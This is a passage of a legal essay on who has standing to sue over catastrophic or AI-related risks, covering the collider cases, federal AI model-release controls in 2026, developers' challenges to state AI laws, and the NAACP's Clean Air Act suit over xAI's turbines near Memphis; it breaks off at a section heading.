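The expected number of victims is the same, but only the cancer risk makes it nearly certain that someone will be hurt. This difference in certainty widens as the population grows. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that Judge Richard Posner once assumed a 1 in 10 million chance per year that an earlier collider on Long Island would destroy the planet. Over ten years, that is about a 1 in a million chance, or 6,000 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive, more than most industrial accidents have caused. Yet on the same assumption there was a 99.9999% chance that nobody would die, and a judge who asks whether the harm is about to happen will naturally call it speculative.

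A shared catastrophe makes it easier for a plaintiff to show that he would be among the victims. Public Citizen could not say which of its members would crash, and the group in *Summers* could not rely on an unnamed hiker, but Wagner would certainly die if the collider destroyed the Earth. He would not need a large organisation, because adding half a million co-plaintiffs would not raise the probability that any of them would be harmed. His case depends on whether *p* is large enough and whether anyone can trust the figure.

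Published estimates of the risk from AI are much higher than those for colliders. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 3% among AI experts. The participants answered in 2022, so the figures are old and serve here only as an illustration. A risk of 0.38% is 1 in 263, about 760 times the industry's figure in the pesticide case.

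However, a suit over one training run concerns only that run, while the forecasts cover everything anyone might do with AI in most of a century. If the run accounted for a thousandth of the total risk, it would add a risk of about 1 in 263,000 on the forecasters' figure, slightly below the risk that sufficed for NRDC, or 1 in 33,000 on the experts' figure, well above it. The thousandth is arbitrary, and nobody can reliably estimate the actual share. A plaintiff would also have to subtract the risk that competitors would create anyway. A defendant's lawyer would attack this part of the calculation first, probably successfully.

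### How much the size of the harm should count

One view is that the required probability should fall as the stakes rise. *Baur* supports this, as does a 1996 D.C. Circuit opinion about forest fires, under which a more drastic injury requires a smaller increase in probability. Sand, in *Standing Uncertainty*, reads the footnote in *Clapper* similarly and argues that "substantial risk" should mean expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. On that approach, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would count for more than a 1 in 10 chance of losing a dollar.

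Johnson found an older example in a coal-mining case. A railway in eastern Kentucky sued a mining company that was removing the pillars of coal that held up the slope above the railway's track. The trial judge refused to stop the company because a landslide would have to happen just as a train was passing. In 1946 an appeals court reversed that decision, saying "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The ruling was about the remedy, not standing. The railway also owned the track below the slope, whereas a citizen who worries about AI in general has no comparable property at risk.

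The problem with "whatever odds" is that it sets no minimum probability. Johnson calculates a risk as *R* = *P* × *L*, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, *R* is zero when the probability is zero but infinite when it is one in a trillion. CERN's scientists had written of "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean either probability. Using finite figures does not help much, because the result depends on uncertain assumptions. Posner valued a life at $50,000 for this purpose and found that the Long Island collider would lose society $100 million. Johnson changed that value to $35,000, raised a guess about research benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year, and arrived at a gain of $1.1 billion.

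If the size of the feared harm alone decided standing, courts would have to hear anyone who alleged a terrible enough catastrophe. Johnson himself worries that frivolous objectors could then halt any project too complicated for a judge to understand.

Judge David Sentelle took the opposing view, that contested forecasts do not belong in court at all. Concurring in the second tyre decision, he complained that the judges had been drawn into a debate about statistics before deciding whether they could hear the case. He thought this was work for congressional committees and agencies, and that judges who kept doing it would find themselves "looking more and more like legislatures". His colleagues said they would have agreed with him if the Supreme Court's precedents had been the only ones that bound them. Judge Kavanaugh also pointed out that people who are hurt can sue for damages afterwards.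 That works for car crashes, but nobody could sue after a black hole destroyed the Earth.

The case for lowering the threshold is stronger if a plaintiff first has to show that the danger is credible. *Baur* is a good model because the government's own studies supported the link between downed cattle and the disease. A severe harm could then make up for a low probability, but not for a lack of evidence. Under such a rule, Wagner would probably still have lost, but a plaintiff who could cite a developer's internal test results might not lose. No court has adopted quite this rule for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

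### Experts with a stake in the answer

Judges normally ask experts whether a danger is credible. Johnson observes that nearly all the experts in the collider dispute feared either for their livelihoods or for their lives. CERN's reassurance came from a panel of five of its own employees, who relied on work by another employee and a physicist about to take up a visiting post there. Johnson thinks a drug company that approved its own product this way would cause a scandal. He also reports that four physicists who reviewed the safety of the Long Island collider regarded a 1 in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "comfortable". One of the four, Frank Wilczek, later joined a brief to the court in Honolulu. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a new brief for physicists on appeal, they complained that Wagner had misread the earlier one as support for his side.

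The usual tests for scientific evidence do not help much here. American judges ask whether an expert's theory can be tested, but only the catastrophe itself could prove Wagner right. They also ask whether the scientific community accepts the theory, but that community was in effect the defendant. Its reasons for believing the collider was safe had also changed. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. Two years later theorists showed that the new collider could, if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then said that any black hole would evaporate, but a leading expert questioned this in 2004 and CERN stopped relying on that argument.

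Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists as well as the science. A judge cannot check the equations but can ask how new the theory is, who pays the reviewers, whether they were under time pressure, and what happens to colleagues who disagree. Courts routinely ask such questions about companies, and the questions suit an AI laboratory at least as well as a physics laboratory. Johnson mentioned artificial intelligence in 2009 as a possible subject of such a case. He took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

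Plaintiffs suing over AI would have one advantage that the collider plaintiffs lacked. CERN's physicists insisted that there was no danger, but the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Judges tend to give weight to admissions that hurt the person making them. The companies could reply that a general warning about the technology doesn't show that a particular model is dangerous.

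Johnson would have lawyers question CERN's staff under oath for signs that they had kept doubts to themselves. He does not solve the problem that a plaintiff usually gets that power only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case, and federal judges dismiss cases like Wagner's for lack of standing. The evidence that might make a fear credible is mostly inside the organisation, so an outsider has to start with whatever a whistleblower, a regulator or the company has already made public.

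## Challenging what a federal agency does or fails to do

Suing a federal agency is easier in one respect than suing a company. A plaintiff suing a company usually has to start without its documents, while an agency has to give reasons for its decision and file the record it relied on with the court. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) also supplies a general cause of action, whereas Hunt had to look for one in state tort law. But the Act works best for people whom the government has ordered to do something, and most people who worry about advanced AI complain that the government has not imposed requirements on anyone.

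### Who can use the Administrative Procedure Act

Section 702 of the Act lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by agency action sue, provided that she has standing and the relevant statute at least arguably protects interests like hers. The second condition, known as the "zone of interests" test, comes from a 1970 Supreme Court case, *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp*. Companies that sold data processing challenged a decision by the official who supervises national banks to let banks sell it too. The companies stood to lose business, and the Court thought that a law confining banks to banking arguably protected the banks' competitors.

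Most plaintiffs pass the test, but postal unions failed it in 1991 when they challenged a rule that let private couriers take over some international mail. Their members might well have lost work, but the Court held that Congress had created the postal monopoly to keep the mail running for everyone, not to protect postal jobs.

Under section 704, a plaintiff without a more specific statute to rely on also needs a "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that the agency must have finished deciding, and that its decision must determine rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. A letter forbidding a company to make a sale can meet this test, but a phone call in which a regulator expresses concern usually does not.

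The Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under the Act. Someone who objects to an executive order generally has to wait until an agency carries it out before suing.

### When an agency does nothing

The Act defines agency action to include a failure to act, but two Supreme Court decisions leave little room to challenge such a failure. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the states from using drugs for lethal injection, because the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its staff and money, and that an agency does not coerce anyone when it declines to act. Congress can overcome the presumption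 by giving the agency guidelines for enforcement, and the Court left open whether judges can review an agency's decision to abandon its duties altogether.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that when an agency fails to act, judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. Federal law required the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain areas in Utah fit to become wilderness, and an environmental group complained that the Bureau was letting off-road vehicles ruin them. Because Congress had left the Bureau to decide how to meet that requirement, there was no particular step for a judge to order.

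A plaintiff who thinks the government should have held back an AI model needs a statute that required an agency to do something specific, such as test the model before its release. A general duty to protect national security would not be enough.

### Massachusetts and the doctors

Refusing to write a rule is different from refusing to enforce one. In 1999 nineteen private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts and others went to court. The Clean Air Act required the agency to set standards for pollutants that in its judgment endangered public health or welfare, and gave people a right to challenge a refusal in court.

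In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five justices let the state sue. Massachusetts owned coastal land that the rising sea was already covering, which gave it an injury of its own even though the cause was global. Because Congress had granted a procedural right to challenge the agency, the state did not have to meet all the usual standards for immediacy and redressability. The majority also thought that a state deserved "special solicitude" because it had given up powers that it might otherwise have used to protect itself, such as invading Rhode Island to cut its emissions or negotiating a climate treaty with China.

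American cars and trucks produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and a new rule would have removed only part of that. The majority found this enough for standing, because slowing the damage would help even if other countries polluted more. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, found no precedent for relaxing the test for a state. A private plaintiff with a similar argument about one AI developer would probably fail, as Hunt did.

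The doctors in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) also objected to how an agency regulated others. Medical associations had petitioned the FDA about mifepristone, as the environmental groups had petitioned the EPA about cars, but a refused petition doesn't give standing without an injury. The doctors said the looser rules might force them to complete abortions against their consciences. The Court answered that federal law already let them refuse, so the rules could not cause that harm. Unlike Massachusetts in the EPA case, the doctors were private parties with no coastline to protect. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho have since taken up the challenge, partly on the ground that their Medicaid programmes pay for treating complications.

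### What later cases did to both decisions

*Massachusetts v. EPA* is still good law, but the Court has not extended it. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana complained that federal immigration officers were arresting too few people, which cost the states money for jails and health care. The trial judge agreed that they had lost money, but eight justices ruled against them, five because a party normally has no legal interest in whether the government arrests or prosecutes somebody else. The majority said *Massachusetts v. EPA* was different because it involved an agency's refusal of a petition for a rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, advised lower courts to leave special solicitude "on the shelf".

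Businesses have found it easier to show that an injury follows predictably from an agency's decision than the doctors' case might suggest. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the EPA's decision to let California require carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. The agency replied that carmakers might sell the same electric cars anyway because customers wanted them. Seven justices rejected this argument on the ordinary economic reasoning that the rules were meant to reduce fuel use, and that fuel sellers lose money when drivers buy less. The fuel producers' injury required only a drop in sales, whereas the doctors' injury required a patient to take the drug, suffer a complication and come to one of them.

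Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, partly because she thought the case would feed a perception that "moneyed interests" can get relief in court more easily. The majority answered that it was applying the same test to everyone. The wording is the same, but a test based on lost sales is easier for sellers to meet.

In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor*, the Supreme Court held that retailers could challenge the FDA's refusal to let a company market menthol e-cigarettes. A statute allowed "any person adversely affected" by such a refusal to sue, and shops that wanted to stock the product joined the manufacturer's suit. The government argued that only the applicant could sue. Seven justices disagreed, reasoning that the phrase has the same broad meaning as in the Administrative Procedure Act and that the shops would either lose the sales or face penalties for making them. A cloud company that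 wanted to resell a blocked AI model could make the same argument if Congress used similar words in a law about AI models.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), by contrast, makes standing harder to establish for anyone harmed by informal government pressure. Two states and five social-media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms into deleting posts. The Court held that they lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had often made their own decisions, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused a particular deletion. In 2026 the federal government's dealings with AI developers raised the same problem.

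### How the government came to clear AI models

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to set up a framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. Under the framework, the developer could also work with officials to choose those partners.

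The framework is voluntary on paper. The order provides that this part cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that the order creates no right a private person could enforce. It cites the Constitution and federal law generally but names no statute as the basis for the framework. The government does not normally need a statute to ask a company to cooperate, but it does if the company cannot refuse.

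Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted access to two AI models without using the framework. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut them off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The department seems to have been concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, a problem Anthropic called minor. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

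Commerce acted under export-control law, using an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows this. The regulation Commerce cited deals with military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology. Fable 5's customers get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that customers can train a rival model on a huge number of answers. The essay finds that argument weak because the same rules exempt ordinary compiled software, which a determined engineer can also reverse-engineer.

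Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, acknowledged that such a letter does not need the formal sign-off from other departments that a licence application needs, S&P Global reported. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

The letter made it harder for a developer to treat the framework as optional. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing regime and adds that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT 5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the order stops short of licensing and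 that a major developer could decline to take part. It also suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic episode affects companies' compliance.

### What Protect Democracy asked for

Officials finished the framework around 1 August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of executive power, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies can release models and which customers can have them, without any legal authority. But the suit asks for documents, and winning it would leave the framework in place.

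In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the records naming trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for companies joining a related scheme for sharing information about software flaws. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited grounds including national security, business secrets and the confidentiality of presidential advice.

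The government listed 30 withheld records. One is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages, dated from late June to mid-September, telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared to receive a covered model early. The last is a draft of the executive order, the only record the government identified as dealing with legal authority. This suggests that the four offices Protect Democracy sued have no separate legal memorandum, though the Justice Department or the NSA may have one.

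### Whether any step is final

A suit under the APA has to attack a particular decision, so it matters which step in the process a plaintiff picks.

| Step | Legal effect | Main obstacle under the APA |
|---|---|---|
| President signs the order | Directs agencies, not companies | The President is not an agency |
| Agencies adopt the framework | None, if it is truly voluntary | Probably not final action |
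| NSA director designates a model as covered | Unclear, since the framework is secret | Probably not final unless duties follow |
| Officials clear named partners | Real, if the developer may not serve anyone else | Plaintiff must prove that the developer had no choice |
| Commerce sends an export letter | Binding, with penalties | Congress removed export controls from APA review |
| Government lets a model go out | None | No action to review, and no duty to act |

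The messages about partners look the most promising for a plaintiff. Officials have presumably finished deciding by the time they tell a company who may have its model. Whether the message has legal consequences depends on what would happen if the company ignored it. If Commerce would respond with another letter, a judge might look past the word "voluntary", since courts consider an action's practical effect as well as its label. But the plaintiff would need evidence of the threat, and the government has withheld the most likely source of that evidence.

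An APA challenge to the export letter fails for a different reason. The letter is about as final as a government decision can be, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the APA's provisions on judicial review. Moloney (2025) similarly criticizes the limits on judicial review of Commerce's list of restricted foreign companies. A challenger can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning plainly outside its powers. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that an *ultra vires* claim is essentially "a Hail Mary pass". In 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese textile company was unlikely to succeed with such a claim against its place on the Commerce list.

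### Who could sue over a release decision

The developer has the clearest injury. Anthropic lost the use of two products and could have sued immediately. It would have had to argue that Commerce had no power over access to a model, or that the letter violated its freedom of speech. A developer may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, because it will need the government's goodwill for its next model, perhaps within months.

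A customer who loses access can show an injury too. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech, presumably a user of the blocked models, sued the United States in federal court in Washington. It argued among other things that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. Since the restrictions ended a week later, a judge might well find that there was nothing left to decide. Under the voluntary framework, the developer might also say that it had chosen its early users itself, and *Murthy* would then be an obstacle. The customer could overcome it with an email in which an official struck the customer off a list.

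Competitors have been able to sue over favours to their rivals since the data processing case. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and jointly sent edits. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer might argue that the big companies helped to write rules it cannot read. Its injury may be hard to show, because officials planned to exempt lower-cost open models from the vetting. It would need to show, for instance, that hospitals or banks were buying only from companies in the scheme. It would also have to name a statute that protects its interests, and the framework does not seem to rest on one.

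Without a statute on reviewing models, someone who thinks the government is too strict can argue that officials have no authority to hold back a model. But someone who thinks the government is too lenient must show that officials neglected a duty, and they have no duty to review models if no law requires it.

A state would run into the same difficulty. It could show an injury of its own if, for example, an AI system had broken into a state university hospital's computers and was likely to do so again. It could not sue the federal government merely on behalf of its worried residents, a rule that the Court repeated in *Murthy*. Massachusetts won by pointing to a law that required the EPA to act once it found a danger. No federal agency has a comparable duty to regulate AI models. The APA lets anyone petition an agency for a rule, but Congress exempted export controls from that provision as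 well.

Even a proper licensing system might not let a state sue. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas tried to challenge a federal licence to store nuclear waste within its borders. Six justices held that it could not, because only a party to the licensing proceeding could go to court and the Commission had never admitted Texas as one. If Congress creates a licence for frontier models, the rules on who may take part in the hearing could matter more than the rules of standing.

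A member of the public who fears a model that the government has cleared is in the same position as the doctors or a worse one, because the doctors at least had an agency decision to challenge. If officials examine a model for 30 days and raise no objection, a court may not recognise that as a decision. That may be one reason why the nonprofits that sought to freeze frontier development in November 2026 sued five companies and no agency.

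People who request records have the easiest path to court. Anyone can make a request and sue if it is refused, without showing how AI might hurt them. They may wait a long time, since the government-wide backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Judges decide independently whether the exemptions apply but tend to defer to officials on national security. But a court order to release even a few of the 28 messages might give a customer or a competitor the evidence to bring a stronger case.

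### Developers rarely have to argue about standing

A developer can show standing much more easily when a law regulates it. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as loans, jobs and housing. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026, almost twelve weeks before the law was due to take effect and when nobody had accused the company of wrongdoing.

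xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) deals with standing in a few paragraphs. The company develops a system that the law covers, it would have to comply or risk $20,000 per violation, and the state had not promised to hold back. It relied on *Susan B. Anthony List*, the 2014 case about the Ohio campaign law, under which a plaintiff does not have to break a law before challenging it. A regulated company's prediction that the state will enforce its own statute is a much shorter chain of events than anything Hunt or Wagner could offer.

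The people whom the Colorado law protected had no such access. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and the legislature had expressly denied individuals a private right of action. A Denver woman who lost a mortgage because of a biased system could not have sued under the statute, while the maker of such a system could sue to have the statute struck down. (She might still have had a claim under older discrimination laws.)

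On 27 April a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, and on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but the governor had already voiced reservations when signing the original law, and a state working group had proposed the new text in March, before xAI sued.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, has done less well in California. On 29 December 2025 it sued over a law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law comes close to regulating training but requires only disclosure. The company argued that the law compels it to speak, destroys its trade secrets and is too vague. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, and by July 2026 the company had appealed to the Ninth Circuit and was already complying, according to Surveillance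 Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

The appeal depends on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the safety-disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, though advocates on the other side think that unlikely. Because a developer can always get a hearing, even a case that is weak on the merits can put a whole class of laws at risk.

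Anthropic had similarly easy access to court in its dispute with a government customer, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Anthropic had refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) asks the D.C. Circuit to review a notice that the department issued under a statute allowing agencies to exclude suppliers they consider a security risk. Congress provided for direct review of such notices, so Anthropic did not need the APA's general cause of action. The court scheduled argument for May 2026. The case is about what the government may do to a supplier, so it will not settle whether anyone may build or release a model.

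Courts have good reason to hear the regulated company, because the state can fine it, and anyone facing a penalty ought to be able to challenge the law's validity. Justice William Rehnquist made a similar point in *Heckler*, that an agency does not coerce anyone when it declines to act. But this arrangement also means that officials can expect a lawsuit if they are too strict with a developer, and usually none if they are too lenient. It is hard to measure how much this changes their decisions, because officials seldom record that they dropped a proposal for fear of being sued.

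Outsiders can still take part in a case that a developer has started. In the California appeal, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief defending the law. Because a friend of the court is not a party, they didn't need standing, but they also could not continue the case if California lost and chose to stop litigating.

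## Neighbours of a data centre: NAACP v. xAI

People who live beside a data centre can often show a harm that has already begun, which Hunt and Wagner could not. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over a gas-fired power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, a suburb of Memphis. The plant supplies Colossus 2, a data centre across the state line in Tennessee and xAI's main site for training its Grok models, according to Beecher Local's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center* (2026). The Clean Air Act lets private parties enforce its rules in court. By the end of October the NAACP had defeated attempts by xAI and the federal government to end the case.

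### The plant and the claims

xAI began running 18 temporary turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025, as Lin reported for Mississippi Today. When the NAACP filed its complaint there were 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized power station. They could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. (Earthjustice is one of two environmental law groups that represent the NAACP.) Nitrogen oxides help to form smog. The plant could also emit up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and an elementary school is a mile away. Nobody measured these amounts at the site. They are estimates of what the turbines could emit, which is also how the Act decides whether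 a plant needs a permit as a major source.

xAI had no air permit. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that temporary turbines did not need one, and xAI argues that they are "mobile sources", a category that includes cars and construction machinery. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, require better pollution controls, and impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The U.S. Treasury would receive almost all of any penalties, though a judge can set aside up to $100,000 for local projects that improve health or the environment.

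The plant kept growing after the suit began, and xAI can evidently add turbines faster than a court can decide whether it needs permission for them. In May, when the NAACP asked the judge for an immediate halt, it counted 33 turbines and potential emissions of 2,507 tons of nitrogen oxides. By June it alleged 57 turbines, according to the Miami Herald's *DOJ tries to block environmental lawsuit against Musk's xAI*. By October its lawyers put the nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons, about three times the original figure.

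### How a citizen suit works

Congress created the NAACP's cause of action in 1970. The U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* section allows "any person" to sue a company that breaks an emission limit or builds a major source of pollution without the required permit. They can also sue the EPA when it fails to perform a mandatory duty. The NAACP therefore did not have to find a duty in tort law, as Hunt did, or show the special injury that nuisance law requires. The Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the main federal statute on hazardous waste contain similar provisions, and courts use decisions under one to interpret the others.

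Before suing over an emission limit, a citizen must give the EPA, the state and the company 60 days' notice, so that officials have time to act and the company to comply. The NAACP sent its letter on 13 February, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), and sued exactly 60 days later.

A citizen cannot sue if the EPA or the state has already started its own civil case and is "diligently prosecuting" it. Courts require some diligence, though not much. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), environmental groups gave notice that they would sue a company over mercury in a South Carolina river. The company asked the state to sue it first, and the state did so on the last day of the notice period. The company's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the company settled for $100,000. The trial judge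 held that this was not diligent prosecution. Neither the EPA nor Mississippi has sued xAI, so this rule does not block the NAACP.

### Standing through members

Even when Congress has authorised a suit, the plaintiff must still show an injury, as the Supreme Court held in *Lujan*. The NAACP cannot itself be harmed by breathing polluted air, so it relies on injuries to its members. Under the Court's 1977 decision in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission*, an organisation has associational standing if at least one member could have sued alone, the case fits the organisation's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part. The last condition explains why groups like the NAACP ask for orders and penalties. A claim for damages over one child's asthma would need the child's medical records, and the family would normally have to bring it.

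The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Laidlaw* is the most useful precedent on what a member has to show. The company had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times, but the trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river. Seven justices held that the relevant injury was to the plaintiffs, not to the river. One member, who lived half a mile from the plant, testified that he would like to fish and swim in the river, as he had when he was a teenager, but stayed away because of the discharges. The Court found his concern reasonable and the change in his habits a sufficient injury.

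In *Clapper*, spending money to avoid surveillance did not give anyone standing, but the majority distinguished *Laidlaw* because nobody disputed that the company in that case was discharging pollutants. A Southaven mother who keeps her son indoors because of turbine exhaust is in much the same position as the man by the river in *Laidlaw*. She would be closer to the lawyers in *Clapper* if she moved away because she feared what a future version of Grok might do.

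In *Laidlaw*, the Court also held that a fine paid to the Treasury can redress a neighbour's injury by deterring the company from polluting again, even though it does not compensate her. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, and in the xAI case the Justice Department has reserved the right to argue his position on appeal.

xAI might obtain permits or remove the turbines before a trial. That would probably end the request for a halt, but the claim for penalties might survive. The Clean Air Act covers past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them, and *Laidlaw* makes it hard for a defendant to escape a case just by stopping.

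### The Fifth Circuit's stricter test

Mississippi is in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that also covers Texas and Louisiana. The court's recent decisions set a stricter traceability requirement for citizens who sue. In 2010 Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil over unauthorised emissions from its refinery and chemical plants in Baytown, near Houston. The trial judge found more than 16,000 days of violations and imposed almost $20 million in penalties.

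The appeals court sent the case back in 2020. Because each violation could carry its own penalty, the plaintiffs needed standing for each one. They did not have to prove that a specific flare had caused a specific member's symptoms. But each violation had to involve a pollutant that causes or contributes to the kind of harm the members described, and a geographic or other link had to make it plausible that the violation had affected them. Under that test, the number of days of violation fell below 4,000 and the penalty fell to $14.25 million.

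In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit left the penalty in place by nine votes to eight, without a majority opinion. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting with seven colleagues, would have required closer proof that particular emissions had harmed particular members.

The NAACP's case fits the 2020 test better than the Baytown case did. ExxonMobil's violations were thousands of separate incidents over several years, some of them small. The NAACP complains of one plant that runs without a permit and emits the same pollutants whenever it operates. Someone half a mile away who smells exhaust should have little trouble meeting the test. Harm from smog is harder to trace to the plant, because smog forms downwind and mixes with fumes from traffic and other industry across the Memphis area. The NAACP points out that the area already fails national smog standards. That makes extra pollution more harmful,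 but it also lets xAI blame other sources for a member's illness. xAI's argument should fail under a test that asks only whether the plant contributes, but it might succeed under Judge Jones's approach.

The NAACP has members in both Mississippi and Tennessee. To win at trial, it will have to name some of them, as *Summers* requires, and show that they are breathing the exhaust.

### The Justice Department tries to end the suit

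On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it over the NAACP's objection. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, a commentary from Harvard Law School's environmental law programme, notes that the United States had never done this in a citizen suit against a private defendant.

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice made a statutory argument that it could drop the case. The government may intervene in a citizen suit "at any time", an intervener becomes a full party, and the federal rules let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The department also cited *Polansky*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a whistleblower's suit under the False Claims Act. In such suits a private person sues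 in the government's name over fraud against it and keeps a share of any money recovered.

The department also borrowed an example that the Supreme Court gave in 1987, in which the EPA agrees not to fine a polluter that promises to install expensive equipment. If a citizen could then sue for the fine, the EPA would find it harder to make such bargains. The worry is fair, but the department did not describe any promise by xAI in return for leniency.

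The department's constitutional argument rests on Article II, which gives the executive power to the President and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". On the department's view, this power includes the choice not to act on a violation, and only officials who answer to the President may seek fines for the Treasury. Scalia had warned in his *Laidlaw* dissent that a citizen with the power to seek such fines becomes "a self-appointed mini-EPA". Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority in that case, also thought the Article II question was difficult. The department asked the judge to avoid the constitutional doubt by reading a right of dismissal into the statute, rather than to strike down citizen suits.

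The department accepted that Congress can let people sue over their own losses, for example when an employer discriminates against them. Its objection is strongest against the penalties, because the NAACP's members receive none of the money. It is much weaker against an order to stop the turbines, because people living nearby would breathe cleaner air. The department answered that a right to dismiss would cover the whole case, including the request for that order.

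Under the Clean Air Act, officials can already block a citizen suit by prosecuting the company themselves. The department objected that this would force the President to bring a case that he thinks nobody should bring. But the government would have had considerable leeway in how it prosecuted. An appeals court has held that the government's prosecution need not be "far-reaching or zealous". Others have let a later settlement between the EPA and a polluter end a citizen's earlier suit, though to settle with xAI the government would have had to accuse it of a violation.

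Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, made the national-security argument in a declaration attached to the motion. He called Grok one of only four proprietary state-of-the-art models that can support national-security work, and one of three suitable for secret and top-secret networks. He credited it with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. He warned that a shortage of energy or computing power could stop the department from using, refining and upgrading the model. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, added that closing the plant would disrupt the state's economy.

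Having set out these reasons, the department told the judge that she had no power to review them.

### The replies

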